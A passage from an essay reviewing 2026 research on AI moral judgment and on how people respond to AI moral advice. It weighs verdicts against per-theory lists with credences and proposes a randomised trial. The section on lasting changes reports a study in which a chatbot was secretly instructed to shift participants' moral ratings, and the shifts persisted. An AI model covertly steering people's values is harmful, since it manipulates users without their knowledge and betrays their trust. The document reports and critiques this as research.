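In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared how often models gave each answer with the share of people who gave it. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human judgments each, and had a model rewrite them so that they no longer resembled forum posts. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

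For the best single models, all from OpenAI, the share of replies that found the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. These models matched people well when people agreed with one another, but the gap grew to about 34 points when people were almost evenly divided, often because a model kept giving the same answer.

This is a failure for a chatbot meant to give each view as often as people hold it, but not necessarily for one that reports its own credences. We would expect a model that rates one side's arguments slightly higher to give the same answer every time. Nor would a closer match prove good judgment, because a model that chose between two answers at random would match an evenly divided public almost perfectly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar effect in several small, older models, which scored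 well on one measure of fit with human choices apparently because their answers were close to random. Russo and colleagues do establish that a chatbot shouldn't use its own answers to estimate what people think. The forum's users aren't a representative sample of the general public either.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most cited values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people. How a question is asked may explain part of this. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write marking criteria for moral dilemmas, as philosophers had done for MoReBench. Three leading models' criteria covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' criteria, while the models' ordinary answers covered 68.2 to 71.9 per cent. Models may therefore be more reliable at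 listing considerations than at weighing them, which favours a list without credences.

Even to give that kind of list, a model has to apply each theory correctly. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had three fairly small open models answer variants of a dilemma from within a single theory, then translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. The variants introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified.

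### Credences in theories

None of this measures how steady a model's credence in a moral theory is. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one elicited verdicts, and 28 tested whether the verdicts were consistent. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models judge by consistent criteria that don't fully match any scholarly theory, so inferring a theory from a model's verdicts is unreliable.

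The closest evidence comes from Madur (2026), *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*. He gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked each for a verdict and the ethical theory behind it. He then turned on the models' option to reason before answering.

| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
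| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Every model changed the theory it named more often than its verdict. This is a reason to be cautious about lists, since theories are what a list adds to a verdict. But the models chose from six theories and only two verdicts, so the theory had more room to change. Naming a theory also isn't the same as giving it a credence. A model that finds two theories almost equally likely could switch between naming one and the other while its credences barely moved.

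Other 2026 work comes close to this question but doesn't answer it. *MET* lets a model choose among grounds for moral reasoning, one of which is to assign relative credibility to competing theories and choose the most probable answer. That option instructs the model how to reason but doesn't measure how steady its credences are. A direct test would ask a model many times for its credences in several theories, varying the wording and order. It would also check that the credences are consistent with each other. If a model gives the family view 60 per cent, its credences in the version that includes cousins and the version that doesn't should add up to 60 per cent.

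### What an unsteady credence does to each format

Suppose an AI's credence in the impartial view varies from one request to the next between 25 and 55 per cent, an invented range centred on 40 per cent. The table shows the totals under expected choiceworthiness, both with the winner's original scores and with the impartial scores divided by 50, which makes the stakes on the two theories almost equal.

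| Credence in the impartial view | Original scores | Impartial scores divided by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Charity 280, family 47.5 | Charity 35, family 45.05 |
| 55% | Charity 568, family 32.5 | Charity 29, family 27.11 |

With the original scores, the charity comes out well ahead at both ends of the credence's range, so the unsteadiness doesn't change the verdict. With the smaller scores, the recommended gift depends on when the winner asks. Whether a model's credences are steady enough for a verdict therefore depends on the exchange rate between the theories, which is disputed.

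The same table shows why the rate at which verdicts change is a poor measure of how much credences change. With the original scores, the verdict would still be the charity even if a credence jumped from 5 to 95 per cent, whereas with the smaller scores a move from 50 to 51 per cent would reverse the verdict.

Now suppose the AI gives a list, and it reports 55 per cent for the impartial view and 45 for the family view on Monday, but 25 and 75 on Thursday. A winner who asks only on Monday cannot know that the other answer was possible, and may give to the charity because the impartial view has the higher number. Someone who asks on both days will see that the credences are unsteady. A verdict based on the original scores would have been "charity" both times, so even someone who asked twice would not have seen the change.

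An AI can reduce random variation by answering several times in private and averaging its credences, which is better than taking the most common verdict. With the smaller scores, credences of 55, 55 and 25 per cent produce two verdicts for the charity and one for the family. Their average is 45 per cent, at which the family wins by 33.09 to 31. Counting verdicts gives the charity's two narrow wins more weight than its one heavy loss.

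Averaging can't remove a consistent bias. If the AI favours whichever reason came last, a thousand runs with the reasons in the same order will all be biased the same way, so it should also swap the order. In Gustafsson's example, following each new credence is worse on every theory. Averaging can solve that problem only if the AI acts on the average instead of its latest answer.

The AI should report any remaining variation in its answer. For example, it could tell the winner, "I put the impartial view somewhere between 25 and 55 per cent, and I would recommend the charity anywhere in that range." The winner then knows that the uncertainty doesn't affect the advice. If the recommendation changes within the range, the AI should say that its credences are too unsteady to settle the question and ask for the winner's credences instead.

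## What experiments show about people who receive AI moral advice

An AI could have steady credences and a defensible rule for combining theories without making the lottery winner any better at judging moral questions. Psychologists have tested how people respond to moral advice from AI, mostly by measuring how far the advice moves their opinions. This is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell why someone's opinion changed. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose answer on an immigration scale moves from 7 to 4 after a short chat with an AI. This person may have reconsidered the issue, or they may have been tired or deferred to the chatbot as an authority.

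### What judging better could mean

A person could become better at moral judgment in at least five senses, and each needs its own test.

| Sense | How to measure it | A test for the lottery winner |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the reasons | Ask people to explain each view and say what would change the recommendation | Can the winner explain why the charity might come out ahead on a less probable theory? |
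| Fit with one's own considered values | Record people's values before the advice, and ask them later whether they stand by their choice | Does the winner still endorse the gift a month afterwards? |
| Resistance to bad advice | Put mistakes in some of the advice and see who rejects it | Does the winner notice that the AI has misread the charity's results? |
| Justified confidence | Check whether confidence falls when the case is close | Is the winner less sure when a small change in the scores would reverse the verdict? |
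| Performance on a new case without help | Set a similar problem later, with no AI | Can the winner think through a choice between tutoring a niece and tutoring strangers' children? |

A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. The winner might understand both theories perfectly and still make a gift they regret. A fair test of whether people resist bad advice has to include good advice too, because someone who ignores all advice will resist bad advice very well.

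Researchers can run all of these tests without knowing which moral theory is true. They can check whether people notice that one option is worse than another on every theory under consideration, and whether people's confidence responds to things that should affect it, such as how narrowly one option beats another.

### Advice with and without reasons

People seem to follow moral advice about as readily whether or not it comes with a reason. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with the bridge version of the trolley problem, where pushing a stranger off a bridge would kill him but save five people. Participants first read an answer from ChatGPT that favoured or opposed sacrificing one person to save five. For some participants, the researchers cut the argument from the answer and left only the recommendation.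 They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards.

| Adviser | Advice | Thought pushing was right, with an argument | Thought pushing was right, without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
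| Moral adviser | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

Changing ChatGPT's recommendation shifted the share of people in favour of pushing by 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made no statistically significant difference in any row. Among people who followed the advice, those who had seen an argument rated it more plausible (4.31 compared with 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). So the argument seems to have made the advice look better without persuading more people to take it. The published version of the study, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

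Every group in the experiment received advice, so the results can't show how much each recommendation changed people's judgments. The bridge case is also unusual. Few people have ever had to think about pushing a stranger off a bridge, and people may hold their views on it less firmly than their views on what they owe their relatives.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas closer to the winner's. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

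In the first of the three studies, 189 participants in the UK read either only selfish or only altruistic advice on six dilemmas. They believed the advice came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

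The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless chatbot's advice at −33 and the good one's at 38. But Landes and colleagues found no significant difference in how far people followed the two chatbots when both gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma.

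People may have judged the final advice on its merits, since an unreliable source can still give a good argument, so this result doesn't necessarily show poor resistance to bad advice. The third study tested this by giving 663 people the same selfish recommendation with one of three accompanying texts. One group read ordinary reasons, such as the usefulness of an extra $100. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

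Advice with ordinary reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons had the opposite effect, moving answers about 7 points towards the altruistic option, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it.

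That conclusion fits the averages, but the ordinary reasons may not have tested it well. They supported breaking a promise to a relative for money, and participants in the first study had rated selfish advice poorly. Better reasons might have persuaded more people than a bare recommendation did. People who received no reasons could also have thought of some themselves, especially because the restated dilemma mentioned the higher price.

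These results suggest that the lottery winner would find a verdict about as persuasive with its reasoning as without it. Showing the reasoning could still protect the winner, because absurd reasoning puts people off only if they can see it. We don't know whether the winner would notice a subtler mistake. For example, if an AI made the impartial theory's scores 50 times too large, its verdict would be mistaken, but the error would look less odd than a reference to a sentient laptop.

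### Distrust of artificial and utilitarian advisers

People say they distrust AI as a moral adviser. Myers and Everett (2025, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) ran four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, comparing artificial and human advisers who gave utilitarian or non-utilitarian advice. Participants trusted the artificial advisers less than the human ones. They also distrusted advisers of both kinds who reasoned in a utilitarian way, and expected AI to reason that way. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human.

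The winner's case combines these sources of distrust. One of Myers and Everett's studies included advice to do the most good impartially at the expense of special obligations, and the winner faces the same conflict in choosing between the malaria charity and the family. A chatbot that recommends the charity therefore gives the kind of advice that people expect from AI and are inclined to distrust. A list might avoid some of this distrust by presenting the utilitarian conclusion as one view among others.

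What people say about an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100) but followed both equally. In the bridge experiment, participants who followed the advice attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to the moral adviser, though the recommendations from both had much the same effect.

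### When two advisers disagree

These experiments all gave people one recommendation at a time, but a per-theory list often contains two that conflict. The closest test of how people handle conflicting advice is the third of four studies in Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026). The 361 participants, all fluent in German, considered two dilemmas about sacrificing someone and two everyday ones. For each dilemma, they read a recommendation and short justification attributed to an AI, and another attributed to a human adviser whose photograph they saw. The two recommendations sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't. ChatGPT had written all the advice, and the researchers varied which adviser appeared to give it.

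When the advisers agreed, their recommendation had a large effect. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the odds of a utilitarian choice were about eight times as high when both advisers recommended the sacrifice as when both advised against it. In the everyday dilemmas, the odds of a selfish choice were nearly six times as high when both gave selfish advice as when both gave altruistic advice. On a 100-point scale, the differences were about 24 and 26 points. Wolff thinks two advisers are more persuasive than one, but he bases this on a comparison with his earlier studies, because this study had no group with a single adviser.

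When the advisers disagreed, people followed the AI and the human about equally often. Few people were undecided even then. Across the four dilemmas, 3 to 10 per cent chose the exact midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 to 7 per cent when the advisers agreed. So a lottery winner given conflicting recommendations would probably still lean towards one gift.

It is less clear how people made up their minds. They tended to follow the adviser they rated more helpful, but they gave the ratings after deciding, so, as Wolff acknowledges, they may have called an adviser helpful because it agreed with them. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the odds of following the AI were about half as high when the human adviser was the same sex as the participant. An adviser's sex has no bearing on whether a sacrifice is right, so conflicting advice doesn't guarantee that people will compare the arguments.

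Unlike this set-up, a list from one AI has no photographs, which removes one irrelevant influence, but it may include credences, which could become another shortcut. The winner might follow the view marked 60 per cent just as some participants followed the adviser who resembled them. Wolff didn't test this, because neither adviser gave a probability or said how much was at stake. The study also didn't ask people to explain the opposing advice, so it can't show whether they understood the disagreement.

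His second study compared people who received advice on everyday dilemmas with people who received none. Selfish advice from an AI raised the odds of a selfish choice by 65 per cent, and altruistic advice lowered them by 25 per cent. Yet advice had no significant effect on how certain people felt. If some of them deferred without understanding the issue any better, this did not show in how certain they felt. To test whether their certainty was justified, a study would have to vary the strength of the arguments and measure whether confidence changed with it.

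### Whether changes last

Advice that changes one answer may matter little if people return to their old view the next day. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that talked about something other than morality. Forty-seven of them rated the cases again about two weeks later.

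| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted for two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over that time, but the difference between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that people didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. Asking participants directly would have given stronger evidence, since people can like a chatbot even when they notice it is trying to persuade them.

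The design also makes part of the change hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate the same case again, because some were extreme by chance. The comparison cases started near the middle, so they would show less of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem.

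Participants rated the same cases each time, so the study shows that an opinion about a particular manager can last, but not that anyone applied a new principle to a different case. The chatbot was also trying to persuade, while an AI that answers the winner's question may not be. Still, if one conversation can change a view for two weeks, someone could keep believing a mistaken verdict after making the decision they asked about.

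### Answers that show several views

Research on answers that present several views has mostly measured whether people like them. The largest study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had 7,434 participants in the United States and covered 20 disputed political issues, including abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each. Some answers argued for one side, and others were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging the trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

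People on opposite sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally, with an average difference below 5 per cent. Participants preferred answers that took their own side, but their approval of balanced answers was less than 10 per cent lower. A developer who chose a balanced format would therefore probably not lose many users.

People can approve of an answer without it improving their judgment. Stray and colleagues also asked whether each answer was fair, whether it was biased, how well it summarised the issue and whether it included the participant's view. Responses to these questions were correlated, and the researchers conclude that they all measure one attitude, approval influenced by ideology. A participant who calls an answer a good summary may therefore have learned nothing from it. The participants were also rating answers about public policy, and most already had a position.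 Someone who has to give away a lottery prize this month might be less satisfied with an answer that doesn't say what to do.

OvertonBench tests for Overton pluralism, or coverage of all reasonable views, by measuring whether people find their own view in an answer. For this benchmark, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions about politics and personal values. Each participant wrote down their view on three questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it. They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with similar views. An answer covers a view if the group that holds it gives an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the average share of views that its answers cover:

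Score = average over questions of (views covered ÷ views found)

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. The eight models' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so on average they did not adequately represent most views. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

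These figures give a rare view the same weight as a common one. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it, and an answer that takes a single stance can do well on it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated that answers which satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models. These single-stance answers are hypothetical, and real ones might not satisfy everyone in the group. But the result shows why a rating of "my view is represented" can't settle which format is better, because a person who already thinks family comes first may feel perfectly represented by an answer that never mentions the malaria charity.

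Answers that cover more views may also seem less neutral. Across seven models and 15 political questions, people in an earlier study tended to see more political slant in models with higher OvertonBench scores. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, which could easily be chance with only seven models.

Researchers can also measure coverage without asking readers. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include more perspectives and counted how many items on a reference list matched something in each answer. Their data came from a collection of machine-generated perspectives that people had reviewed. Such a count can show that an answer contains a view, but a reader may still miss the view, misunderstand it or find it badly put.

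*AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, September 2026) reports a pilot study in which 29 people wrote what a company should do about a product defect it hadn't fully disclosed. One group had to use AI, one could choose to, and one had to work without it. Three coders who didn't know who was in which group counted the different perspectives in each response, such as legal or technical ones, and the different counterarguments.

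| Group | Perspectives, on average | Counterarguments, on average |
|---|---|---|
| AI forbidden (10 people) | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| AI optional (10 people) | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| AI required (9 people) | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The difference in perspectives was statistically significant, but the difference in counterarguments was not. Most people in all three groups concluded that the company should tell its customers. Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. People also had the AI's help while they wrote, and some may have reworded its list. Nobody tested whether they could produce as many perspectives on another problem without the AI.

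The lack of a clear increase in counterarguments is a concern for the per-theory list, because a winner who already favours the family could read about the impartial theory without considering what it implies about their own plan. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed a prototype called CONSIDER to make people face the opposing case. It first asks for a user's view and reasons, then writes a summary for the user to confirm. A separate AI agent builds an opposing set of values, and another argues from it. Fixing the opposing position in advance is meant to stop the AI from softening it to please the user. The system ends by showing where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

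Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed the risks that users might treat the conversation as a contest to win or become more attached to their original view. No experiment has yet shown whether it helps anyone. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for studies of whether users understand their own and opposing positions better, and whether they use that skill in conversations with other people. Those would be much better measures than approval or a change of opinion.

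### A trial of verdicts and lists

None of these experiments gave one group an overall verdict and another a per-theory list based on the same credences, then compared how well the groups could judge. The indirect evidence supports a cautious expectation that a recommendation will influence many people, whether or not it comes with reasons. Without a recommendation, people have none to defer to, but they may choose between the theories on grounds just as poor. Most will probably not mind a balanced answer. The evidence does not show that lists make people better judges or that verdicts make them worse.

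A randomised trial could settle much of this. Every participant would read the same facts about a choice like the lottery winner's, along with one of five answers assigned at random.

| Arm | What the AI's answer contains |
|---|---|
| Facts only | No moral advice |
| Bare verdict | The recommended gift |
| Verdict with workings | The recommended gift, what each theory implies, the credences, the stakes and the combining rule |
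| Full list | What each theory implies, the credences and the stakes |
| Short list | What each theory implies and the credences |

The most important comparison is between the verdict with workings and the full list, which differ only in whether the AI combines the theories and recommends a gift. Comparing the two verdicts would show what the workings add, and comparing the two lists would show whether people use information about stakes. The researchers could make the answers equally long by restating the facts in the shorter ones, as Landes and colleagues did with their advice without reasons.

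To measure deference, the trial should vary which gift the AI recommends, which it could do honestly by using two exchange rates. The winner's original scores favour the charity, while dividing the impartial scores by 50 favours the family. If this change in stakes shifts people's gifts towards the favoured recipient much more in the verdict arms than in the full-list arm, the recommendation itself is influencing them. Participants should have real money to give, perhaps £20 each, since people may take an imaginary prize less seriously.

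The five senses of better judgment would each have a measure:

- **Understanding:** participants explain both theories and say what would change the recommendation or their own choice. Markers who don't know which answer they saw score the explanations.
- **Fit with values:** participants describe what matters to them before seeing the answer, and say a month later whether they stand by the gift.
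- **Resistance:** in a second case, the AI misreads the facts for half the participants, for example by counting ten times as many children as the charity helped. The researchers compare how far the mistake moves people in each arm, and correct it before the session ends.
- **Confidence:** participants state their confidence in one case where the options are close and one where they aren't.
- **New cases:** participants work through an unfamiliar problem without AI, once on the same day and again a month later.

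The new problem could be about someone with one free afternoon a week, who might tutor a niece, tutor children at a struggling school, or teach them all together. Markers would check whether participants consider both relatives and strangers, and whether they notice that the shared lessons might be nearly as good as the best option under both the impartial theory and the family theory. Adding an option that is worse than another on every view would help identify participants who had stopped comparing. Markers would not give credit for siding with either theory or for using expected choiceworthiness.

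The trial would need about 1,950 people at the follow-up, or about 390 in each arm, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two arms. Teng and colleagues lost 6 of their 53 participants in two weeks. At the same rate of loss, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,200 people, and probably more if the follow-up came after a month.

If people who read the full list did better on the new problem a month later than people who read the verdict with workings, an AI would have a strong reason to hold back its recommendation when someone wants to learn. If the two groups did equally well, within a margin set in advance, the recommendation would do little harm to readers' learning and would save them the work of combining the theories. If neither group did better than people who had only the facts, readers would have learned nothing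 lasting from either format.

One session can't reproduce the effects of asking a chatbot for moral advice every week for years. A longer trial could recruit people who already do this, assign each participant to one format for six months, then take the AI away and test them on new cases. This would directly test the worry that people who follow moral advice lose practice at judging for themselves.
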